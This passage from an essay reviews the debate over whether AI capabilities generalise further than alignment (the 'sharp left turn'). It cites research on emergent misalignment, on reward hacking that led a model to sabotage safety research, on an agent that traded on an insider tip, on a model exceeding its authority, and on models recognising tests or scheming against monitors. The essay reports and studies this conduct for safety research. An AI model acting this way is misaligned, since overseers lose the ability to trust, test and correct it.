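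One reply is that the model could want to have whatever values its developers want it to have. The essay answers that developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires. This would still simplify the problem, since they would need to get one desire right instead of all of them. But that desire is close to corrigibility, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider especially hard to instil.

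The essay also points out that training can teach skills even when developers make mistakes. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still learn a lot. Mistakes are more likely to prevent a model from learning the intended values. A model with something like human empathy might spend time wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems was the best use of its effort, and so score slightly worse than a model that simply solved them. Training would then favour the second model. These thought experiments don't show how large such effects are in practice.

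### Kumar's arguments for and against

In *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar collected nine arguments for the claim and seven against it, because he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not argued for it in much detail. Some of the nine rely on the evolution analogy or on the free parameter in Soares's account. Others are about how much a system has to learn.

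One of these is that the laws of good reasoning are short, while any description of "doing what people mean" is long. Training tends to find simple solutions first, so it should find general intelligence before alignment. The best counterargument on Kumar's list is that alignment needs only a pointer to what people want. A capable model must already understand what people want to predict what they write and do. Developers then only have to connect its motivation to that knowledge, and specifying the connection can take much less information than the knowledge itself.

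Kumar supports this by comparing training costs. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, but fine-tuning it to summarise texts cost only thousands. This shows that developers can redirect a model's abilities cheaply, but not that they have directed them at the right target, because a pointer to the wrong target can be just as simple as a pointer to the right one. "What people want" and "what raters approve of" are both simple pointers, and Yudkowsky argues that training often can't distinguish them.

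Another counterargument is that training corrects goals as well as beliefs. Developers collect large amounts of data about which answers people prefer, and capable AI could help them collect more. A commenter answered that training corrects the model according to a score, which doesn't capture what people really want. A system that took control of the scoring would get the highest score. Another commenter asked how developers would notice that their feedback had gone wrong, since they would have to rely on another judgement of their own, which could also be mistaken.

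A third commenter thought that people's judgement was good enough where it mattered most, because people are inconsistent about borderline cases but reliably say that they don't want to be killed. This helps only if they understand what a plan would lead to, which the commenter hoped other AI systems could explain, for example by debating the plan in front of a human judge. The reply was that a hostile system would look for the cases in which people are easiest to fool, so in nearly every case exposing a deception would have to be easier than carrying it out.

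Another exchange was about how rewards affect a model. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, the model won't necessarily aim to avoid penalties. The penalty changes the model, but it might make it more honest, make it lie only when nobody can check, or change it in some other way. Knowing what is rewarded or penalised isn't enough to predict which will happen.

Kumar also includes the argument that companies will put much more effort into capabilities than into alignment, because making models capable earns them more, at least at first, and data about the world are cheaper than data about what people want. This difference in effort would produce a gap even if alignment were no harder to generalise, but it is also the easiest cause to change, since companies can decide to spend differently.

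### Judging an outcome and achieving it

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a passing suggestion in a paper on training with human feedback. The suggestion was that the reward model often used in such training, which scores the answers of the model being trained, usually generalises better than the model it scores. If so, a system's ability to judge which outcomes are good should generalise further than its ability to bring them about.

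Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a deadly plague but is certainly against making one. Similarly, developers could teach an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet, and the AI would still have those preferences when it became able to do them.

Millidge gives five reasons to think judging is the easier skill:

- **Reward models are small.** Developers often make one by adding a simple component to a large language model, and it works well without much effort.
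- **Caution is a safe response to doubt.** A system that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad. It can't deal with doubts about how to achieve something so easily.
- **Checking is easier than finding.** It usually takes much less work to check a proof than to discover one.
- **People rarely mistake bad outcomes for good ones.** Most of their problems come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it.
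- **Children judge before they can achieve.** They know very well whether they like a new situation, long before they can do much about it.

The first reason supports the pointer argument, because the small component relies on everything the large model has learned. The second works only if the system recognises that it is uncertain. The CoinRun agent showed little sign of doubt and mostly ran past the coin.

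The comparison with proofs works well for outcomes that people can understand, but less well for plans. A proof checker applies fixed rules, while someone judging a plan to reorganise a country's electricity supply has to predict its effects, which is itself a difficult skill. Yudkowsky similarly says that people can't tell whether an advanced system's output will have good consequences just by inspecting it.

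The gap in the argument is clearest in the example of children. Their behaviour is evidence that values, once acquired, extend easily to new situations, but not that a learner acquires the values its teachers intended. A toddler who screams for a third ice cream has no trouble judging the outcome by her own values, and her parents' difficulty is that she doesn't share theirs.

Millidge concludes that AI systems are increasingly unlikely to misunderstand human values. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on misunderstanding, since a system could understand human values without sharing them, just as a swindler may understand what his victims want. Millidge partly acknowledges this problem. He says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of a system that acts without explicit planning, and he warns that a system trained hard against a much weaker reward model may find answers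 that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

Pope is optimistic for a different reason. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the 88 possible pairs to conflict catastrophically. For example, training with human feedback should still work when developers change how much data they use for a model of a given size. Some techniques would need ordinary engineering work to adapt. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new design may have very different internals. He also recommends choosing pairs at random and measuring how much the two interfere with each other.

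This is a sensible test of ordinary progress, but Pope's eleven advances are mostly improvements in efficiency and design, such as better ways to divide work among chips. None of them lets a model work for months on its own ideas, so even 88 successes would provide little evidence about the effects of that kind of change.

Pope thinks that even his riskier case, in which AI systems refine their own training data, is manageable, because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. This argument depends on what counts as similar. When the CoinRun agent ran to the right past a coin, it was acting much as it had in training, but not as the experimenters wanted.

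### Why both sides can seem right

Byrnes thinks the two sides are imagining different situations. The optimists describe an AI with a robust motive to be helpful or obedient, and point out that such a motive can guide it through many kinds of tasks. The pessimists ask whether the motive would persist through open-ended learning.

Optimists could answer that people will take part in every step. Whenever a team of humans and AI systems discovered something, the humans could explain what they wanted given that discovery. Byrnes doesn't expect people to stay that closely involved. He also thinks plans to have AI do the alignment research rest on a circular assumption. He accepts that AI tools might make researchers perhaps 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would need systems that learn autonomously, which are the systems the research was supposed to make safe.

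They could also argue that the AI will keep its good motives because it will direct its inventiveness at the task. An AI that designs proteins would look for new ideas about proteins, not for new ways to satisfy its own desires. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless. According to Byrnes, Soares is more pessimistic because he thinks open-ended learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals.

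Another possibility is to give an AI the intended goal explicitly, using tools that examine its internal workings. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he leans towards pessimism because the goal would have to survive repeated changes without correction, and there is no precedent to learn from.

Finally, people could accept whatever values a well-designed AI arrived at, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next without knowing what it will choose. Byrnes thinks this would require AI with human-like social and moral drives, and he doubts that current training produces them. Success would also no longer require the AI to aim at what its developers intend.

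The disagreement is therefore partly about how often people will check. An AI's motives need to last only from one check to the next.

### What the CoinRun agent shows

An experiment tests the claim directly if it puts a system that behaved well into a new situation and measures both its skill and its behaviour there. If the system is still skilled but no longer behaves well, the result supports the claim. An experiment in which more training makes a system behave badly shows instead that developers can damage a system's alignment by accident.

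By this standard, the CoinRun experiment is a small but direct test, because Langosco and colleagues moved the coin without retraining the agent. Kumar counted demonstrations like this as only weak support for the claim, because they show that the outcome is possible but not how common it is.

The agent was also much simpler than a language model. It learned from images of the game and was never trained on text about coins or why people might want them. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that behaviour generalises further when it depends on concepts than when it depends on direct perception. If that is right, a language model that understands the instruction "get the coin" might do better. A small change to the training levels reduced the problem, but the experimenters already knew which two goals they had to tell apart.

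### Bad behaviour that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none.

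The researchers also trained models on similar code in conversations where the user had asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The models that did become misaligned seem to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant secretly harming the people it worked for.

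The fine-tuning rewarded bad behaviour, so this experiment doesn't directly test whether capabilities generalise further than alignment. It does show that alignment can be brittle, since a narrow set of examples damaged behaviour in many other areas. It also counts against the view that values don't generalise, because a bad disposition generalised very widely, and perhaps a good one could too.

Some evidence bears on how a disposition could spread like this. In an introduction to the work of Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the study, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes research that found internal representations of traits such as maliciousness and excessive flattery. Researchers can monitor these representations and strengthen or weaken them. If a narrow set of examples strengthens one, it could affect answers on every subject.

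*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, found a similar effect without training a model directly on the misbehaviour it later showed. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to get the reward without solving the problems properly, which is known as reward hacking. At about the same point, it began to do worse on a range of alignment tests. In one, it tried to sabotage AI safety research in 12% of trials.

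The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, mostly on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. This comes closer to testing the claim, because good behaviour learned in one setting didn't carry over to another where the model was still capable. However, the earlier training had taught it to cheat in agent-like tasks, which confounds the comparison.

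The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated at the programming tasks, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that it no longer learned to associate cheating with being an assistant that betrays people. The effect of a reward therefore depends on what the rewarded behaviour appears to mean, which supports the commenter's claim that models do not simply end up pursuing the reward itself.

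More varied safety training also helped. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes making it much more varied, with decisions such as whether to evade human control and what to do with an opportunity to run the world. It warns that this training might backfire if it amounted to lying to a highly intelligent system, which could recognise that the opportunity wasn't real.

### The same request in an unfamiliar form

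The 2026 study that bears most directly on the claim is Li, Sovrano and colleagues' *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote requests using a simple, reversible rule that preserved the meaning but made the text look unlike ordinary language. They prepared eight models to work with the rewritten text, some by further training and others with examples in the prompt. Then they measured how well the models answered exam, science and mathematics questions, and how often they went along with harmful requests, in both the original and the rewritten form.

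The models' capabilities mostly carried over to rewritten text better than their avoidance of harmful answers did. When the text was rewritten, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had been trained further, lost about 10 points on the exam questions and did slightly better on the other two tests, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose parameters the researchers did not change, lost at most about 7 points on any of the three tests, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43%. Li and colleagues report a similar gap for resistance to flattery and for fairness.

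Before the training, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on all the rewritten questions and gave no harmful answers to the rewritten requests, presumably because it couldn't work with the text. The model then gained that ability, but much of its earlier restraint did not carry over. This is the pattern the claim predicts, on a very small scale.

Not every model followed this pattern. The rate of harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 0% to only 12%. One open model kept most of its ability in science, but its score in mathematics fell from 75% to about 5%, so models don't always keep their abilities either. Another showed no gap, probably because it already gave harmful answers to about 80% of the original requests.

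The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The extra training consisted mainly of useful tasks, so the models practised being competent in the new form much more than being safe in it. This imbalance is fairly realistic, because companies also tend to train new abilities more thoroughly than restraint, as Kumar's argument about effort predicts. For the results above, the fine-tuned models were also trained on some harmful examples, although the researchers found that the gap could appear without them. Each test had only 100 questions.

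Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of alignment. A model that fails to refuse is doing what its user asked and has not acquired a goal of its own. The study is therefore good evidence that trained restraints can generalise less well than skills, but much weaker evidence that a capable system would turn against its developers.

### Good behaviour that carried over

Other experiments have found that alignment training can generalise well beyond its examples. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models with human feedback, almost all of it on requests in English. These models also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though the fine-tuning data contained very few such examples. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with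 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The tendency that generalised here was to do what the user asked, which can include harmful things. *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) is a better test of restraint. The models in it were trained to avoid abusive language using only English examples. In one small model, the average chance of an abusive continuation across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

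This seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues, since both studies changed the form of a text and kept its meaning. The results may differ because the model Li and colleagues studied had already learned all 17 languages from ordinary text, and probably represented an insult in much the same way in each, but the rewritten text in the later study was new to the models. If so, trained restraint generalises through connections that a model formed in its main training, and is less likely to extend to abilities it acquires afterwards.

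In one study, alignment improved with model size. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had people try to provoke harmful answers from models with between 2.7 billion and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback became harder to provoke as they got larger, though other kinds of model showed no such trend. This counts against the idea that alignment always falls behind as capability grows. But the largest of these models was weak by the standards of 2026, and the people testing it could easily understand everything it wrote.

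### Whether capable models keep within their authority

A more practical test is whether models working as agents do only what they are authorised to do. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, did not reliably do so in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. The model was very capable, so this is at least an example of high capability without dependable restraint.

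It doesn't show that restraint got worse as capability improved. A more capable model can take on longer tasks, which give it more chances to overstep. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of exceeding their authority at any decision. If the older model makes 10 decisions in a typical task and the newer one makes 200, the older will overstep in about 10% of tasks and the newer in about 87%. The newer model would be far more dangerous to leave unsupervised, even though its restraint at each decision is just as good.

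To separate the two effects, testers would have to give both models tasks of the same length and compare how often they overstep. If the newer model overstepped more often, that would support the claim that alignment is falling behind. If the rates were the same, the company would still have a serious problem, because its models would have to become more restrained each time tasks got longer just to keep the risk from growing.

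## What good behaviour today shows about later systems

People mostly use "sharp left turn" to deny that success with present AI systems will carry over to later ones. For example, a company reports that its models refuse harmful requests and accept correction, and a critic replies that the company has only tested them before the turn. In Soares's story, OpenMind's staff had equally good results. The critic may be right, but could give the same reply to any good result, so it matters which results would count as evidence about later systems.

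### Plans that might not survive the turn

A month after naming the sharp left turn, Soares applied the argument to other people's research in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He considered whether each plan, if it succeeded, would help keep a system aimed at a chosen goal once its capabilities had generalised far. Most of the review consists of imaginary conversations with the researchers. He warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them, and several replied.

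**Truthful AI.** Owen Cotton-Barratt and others had proposed making AI systems truthful, so that people could ask a system whether it was plotting to deceive them. Soares objects that developers would have to instil truthfulness and then preserve it through the turn, and he sees no reason why it would survive better than any other trained property. He says nobody knows how to make a system keep even the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond after its capabilities leap, and diamond is only carbon atoms in a regular lattice. Truth is much harder to define, he argues, because it depends on what the operators understand and on which phrasings count as manipulation.

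Cotton-Barratt replied that he and his co-authors had not been trying to solve this problem. They hoped that work on truthfulness would leave society better prepared and attract people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment. He accepted that Soares could criticise him for not working on the hard part, but denied that he had missed the point. He added that he couldn't yet see the hard part clearly enough to work on it directly.

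**Eliciting latent knowledge.** This plan, developed at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, trains a second system, a "reporter", to reveal what the main AI knows, such as whether it is considering deception. Soares objects that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, so developers might not be able to use gradient descent to correct it quickly. The reporter might also be unable to read the AI's new concepts. He imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They learn to decode what an animal sees, but their scanners are of little use once humans appear and start thinking about topology. If the reporter did keep up, it might have gone through a sharp left turn too, and developers would need a way to keep it truthful.

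Christiano found these objections too vague to use. His group writes down specific ways in which an AI's abilities could grow outside training, such as trial and error after release or longer chains of logical deduction, and checks whether a reporter could follow them. He thought some of these were real problems, but none looked fatal. He wanted Soares to describe what an AI might be thinking that would defeat the method. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that finding a precise description may be the hard part, so people who work only on problems they can already describe may never reach it. Wentworth may be right, but Christiano's request is still reasonable, because nobody can test a method against a danger that hasn't been described in any detail.

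**Careful training.** Soares attributes a third plan to a "fairly straw version" of people who think like Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. They would train the AI while watching for signs that it was learning the wrong goals, and hope for the best. He says this doesn't begin to deal with the problem that AI systems will be drawn toward general capabilities but not toward alignment. Shah agreed that his plans would do little if that happened. He was working on them because he thought a sharp left turn was unlikely, and he wanted oversight strong enough to find problems in a system's reasoning as well as its actions. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, and objected mainly to Soares's confidence in it.

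Shah and Soares therefore largely agree about what careful training would achieve after a sharp left turn, but disagree about whether one will happen. The review assumes that one will.

Wentworth's research programme is one of the few that Soares thinks would address the problem. Wentworth suspects that which concepts are useful depends largely on the world, so people could learn to recognise those concepts even in an alien mind. Soares doubts this. If Wentworth is right, developers could find a chosen concept inside an AI after the turn, which is the first step towards directing the AI at it.

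Soares counted at least nine approaches that assumed the problem away or tried to get round it, and only four or five that worked on it directly. MIRI supported about three of those four or five. He says this is no coincidence, because MIRI funded or offered to fund almost everyone whose work he thought would help. The count is good evidence that few researchers shared his view of the problem, but it doesn't show that his view was right.

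### The evidence Soares ruled out

In his original essay, Soares says he is not reassured by language models learning to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. He expects systems to score increasingly well on measures of alignment before the turn, and thinks this will create a false sense of security.

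He anticipates the objection that nothing could then refute him. He answers that he is naming this evidence in advance, partly so that he can refer back to the essay when people ask him to change his mind. He admits that his view has the "inconvenient property" that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared.

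He gives three things that could change his mind:

- **Theory:** a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his account.
- **Thresholds:** AI systems that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He hopes he would recognise these levels when he saw them.
- **Superintelligence:** a fully superintelligent system that had not taken the turn. He says this would convince him, but too late to affect his work.

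Watching AI develop could provide only the second item on Soares's list in time to be useful, and he doesn't define it. The list needed conditions as specific as the one raised by a reader of his review, who asked whether he would change his mind if models got smoothly better at in-context learning as they grew.

A forecaster can reasonably say in advance that certain evidence won't bear on a prediction. Engineers learn little about whether a bridge would hold a lorry by watching bicycles cross it for a year, and they can say so before the year begins. But an engineer who expects the bridge to collapse under a lorry can't use the bicycle crossings as evidence for that either. If models would behave well now whether or not a turn is coming, belief in the turn has to rest on other grounds, such as the arguments from the attractor well and human evolution. Someone who finds those arguments weak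 has no reason to be convinced by Soares's list.

Ngo acknowledged a similar weakness in his own position. He thought ideas nobody had considered yet might make alignment easier, so Soares couldn't refute him by listing ideas that fail.

### How far good behaviour should move a belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Let T mean that a sharp left turn is coming, and G that present models behave well. Bayes' rule gives the probability of T after someone has observed G:

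P(T | G) = P(G | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(G | T) × P(T) + P(G | not T) × P(not T)]

Suppose someone thinks a sharp left turn is 50% likely, and that today's good behaviour has a probability of 0.95 if a turn is coming and 0.99 if not. The even starting odds cancel, so seeing good behaviour lowers the probability of a turn only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%. If a coming turn had a 50% chance of causing visible trouble by now, the probability would fall to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.99), or about 34%.

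| Chance of good behaviour if a turn is coming | Chance if no turn is coming | Belief after good behaviour | Belief after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 49% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 34% | 98% |

The last column shows that a believer in the sharp left turn can consistently treat good behaviour as almost no evidence against it and bad behaviour as strong evidence for it. In the first row, bad behaviour is rare either way, but five times as likely if a turn is coming. A believer who reasons this way can't claim to have expected bad behaviour all along, because if they had, good behaviour would have counted against the turn.

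Small changes can also add up. With the numbers in the first row, 17 independent observations of good behaviour would reduce the belief to about a third. But successive models are far from independent. Companies train them in similar ways and try to remove any misbehaviour they can see before release, so each new well-behaved model adds less evidence than the one before.

Which row is closer to the truth depends largely on whether misalignment develops continuously. If it does, weak systems should show the clumsy versions of it that Kulveit expects, and not finding them would be good news. If misalignment appears only past some threshold, we should expect no signs of it before then. DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity favours something like the second row, and Soares's attractor well favours the first. Two people could therefore agree about every test result, reason correctly,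 and still arrive at 34% and 49%.

The calculation also treats good behaviour as a single fact, but the record is mixed. *Monday AI Radar #22*, a 2026 newsletter, describes an argument by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that current models show a pattern of mundane misalignment, which could become catastrophic if developers don't fix it. Such misalignment would be dangerous even without a sharp left turn. Since a sharp left turn starts from an aligned system, a model that already misbehaves is evidence that alignment is difficult, but not necessarily that a turn is coming.

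### Optimists and pessimists in 2025 and 2026

The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes the case for optimism in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (November 2025). He is fairly but not fully convinced that models increasingly do what their developers intend. He finds them nice and somewhat naive, and thinks more training has generally made them better at following instructions.

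One of his examples is a test of an AI trading agent. Colleagues told the agent about a coming merger, said they were relying on it, and warned that using the tip might be insider trading. The agent bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had guessed what its managers wanted. It misbehaved in nearly 0% of trials when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, and in nearly 100% when they encouraged it. This is good evidence that the agent follows clear instructions, but Soares would expect the same of a system that had not yet gone through a sharp left turn.

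Garriga-Alonso considers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to keep a takeover plot out of their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen one there. He asks why they would suddenly start plotting.

A commenter answered that a chess program doesn't aim for good endgames until it is strong enough to distinguish them from bad ones. Similarly, an AI might not seek power until it was capable enough to see how power would help. Garriga-Alonso replied that a chess program that could talk would constantly talk about winning. He argued that models are trained on text explaining that power is useful for almost any goal, and that all sorts of bad ideas appear openly in their reasoning, but seeking power does not. Another commenter objected that his argument would equally show that future AI will never do anything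 clever that today's models don't do. This objection is stronger than the first, because new abilities do appear in later models.

In the same discussion, Garriga-Alonso agreed that it is an open question whether models would stay aligned if they kept learning after training, since nobody had been able to test such systems. He guessed that they would tell themselves to keep being good. Byrnes calls this shift to continued learning the sharp left turn, so Garriga-Alonso's optimism is mainly about systems that have not gone through it.

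His optimism also depends on AI progress staying continuous. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. He expects this because new models need enormous amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a very smooth trend.

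Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is less confident. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. They are still sometimes dishonest and exploit flaws in how developers reward them. The graphs illustrate his intuitions, not measurements.

Barak thinks the most important good news is that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the level at which people can supervise them reliably. He links this to the absence of very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. If models started scheming, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment, because the models already understand a good deal about their situation. He therefore wants researchers to keep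 checking for scheming.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, also considers current models fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, or those of a typical person. But he thinks researchers have faced only the easy versions of the main problems. People can still check what models do, though they may need help with long records. Misbehaving models have also been easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad reasoning and hid their aims poorly.

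Hubinger argues that misalignment could become harder to detect as capabilities grow. He thinks of a model as playing characters it has learned from text. A weak model plays a real superintelligent AI badly, so training favours simpler characters based on fiction about AI. A more capable model can play the superintelligent AI well, and training may then favour that character. Whether the character is aligned depends on the model's prediction of how such an AI would behave, and a misaligned one would be much better at concealing itself. This could happen gradually, without a single leap in general capability.

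Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far more capable than people. Leike and Hubinger agree with Soares that the hardest case is untested, but they expect to learn more before it arrives. Leike says developers can improve their safeguards step by step alongside their models, and Hubinger wants to deliberately recreate the hard problems in models that people can still check.

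### Estimates that have changed

Several researchers have revised their estimates, though none of the revisions below is specifically about a sharp left turn. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the probability of three ways a model could become catastrophically misaligned. The first was that training on text prediction would produce a misaligned agent by itself. He has since lowered that estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%, because much larger models trained this way still seem to be predictors without aims of their own. He was already more worried about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which rewards a system for gaining resources and influence. He had put that risk at 20–25%, and he still considers it the most worrying because developers have done too little of this training to find out whether it produces misaligned models.

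David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a much larger change in January 2026. According to Transformer, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected, and is optimistic about using AI to oversee AI.

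If we take the middle of each range, Dalrymple's change in estimate implies evidence about 12 times as likely if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does. Hubinger's implies a ratio of about 2.6 for his narrower question. The ratio in the first row of the table above was only 1.04. A change as large as Dalrymple's therefore makes sense only for someone who had expected to see serious trouble by now, or who has learned something besides that models behave well.

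A commenter on Garriga-Alonso's essay, who had worked on training models not to scheme, drew the opposite lesson from the same period, saying that the past year had made alignment look at least as hard as before. The commenter cited coding models that cheated, narrow training that caused misbehaviour elsewhere, and models that could detect when people were testing them. The commenter said that training against scheming had generalised better than expected, but clearly not well enough.

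### What researchers could look for

To test whether good behaviour today predicts good behaviour in later systems, researchers could introduce one of the suspected causes of a sharp left turn on a scale small enough to control. This would be a better test than more conversations with polite chatbots, which would do little to settle the question. Before the experiment, both sides could write down how likely they think each result is, which would stop either from reinterpreting the result later.

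| What researchers could do | A result that would favour a sharp left turn | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to run a simulated business for months | It begins to seek power and conceal this, though it behaved well after training on short tasks | It stays within its operators' limits, and its internal workings show no sign of concealment |
| Let a model keep learning after its training ends | It keeps its skills but loses its trained restraints as it discovers new options | Its restraints last as well as its skills |
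| Give a model new abilities in many fields at once | Several alignment methods that used to work fail together | The old methods work after ordinary adjustments |
| Predict how a stronger model will behave from experiments on weaker ones | The predictions are accurate for its skills but fail for its goals | The predictions are equally accurate for both |

The first experiment follows Hubinger's proposal to study long tasks in constructed cases. The third could supply the threshold that Soares left undefined, if he and his critics first agreed on how many fields the model had to master. A good result would still be weaker evidence about systems far more capable than the one tested, but it would be harder to dismiss than correct answers to moral questions.

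All four experiments depend on the model behaving normally while people are watching. Hubinger hopes tools for examining a model's internal workings will help, because a more capable model may get better at pretending to be aligned in a test but no better at avoiding thoughts about the pretence. Researchers would have to try those tools on models whose hidden aims they already know, and fairly soon, since models are already getting better at recognising tests.
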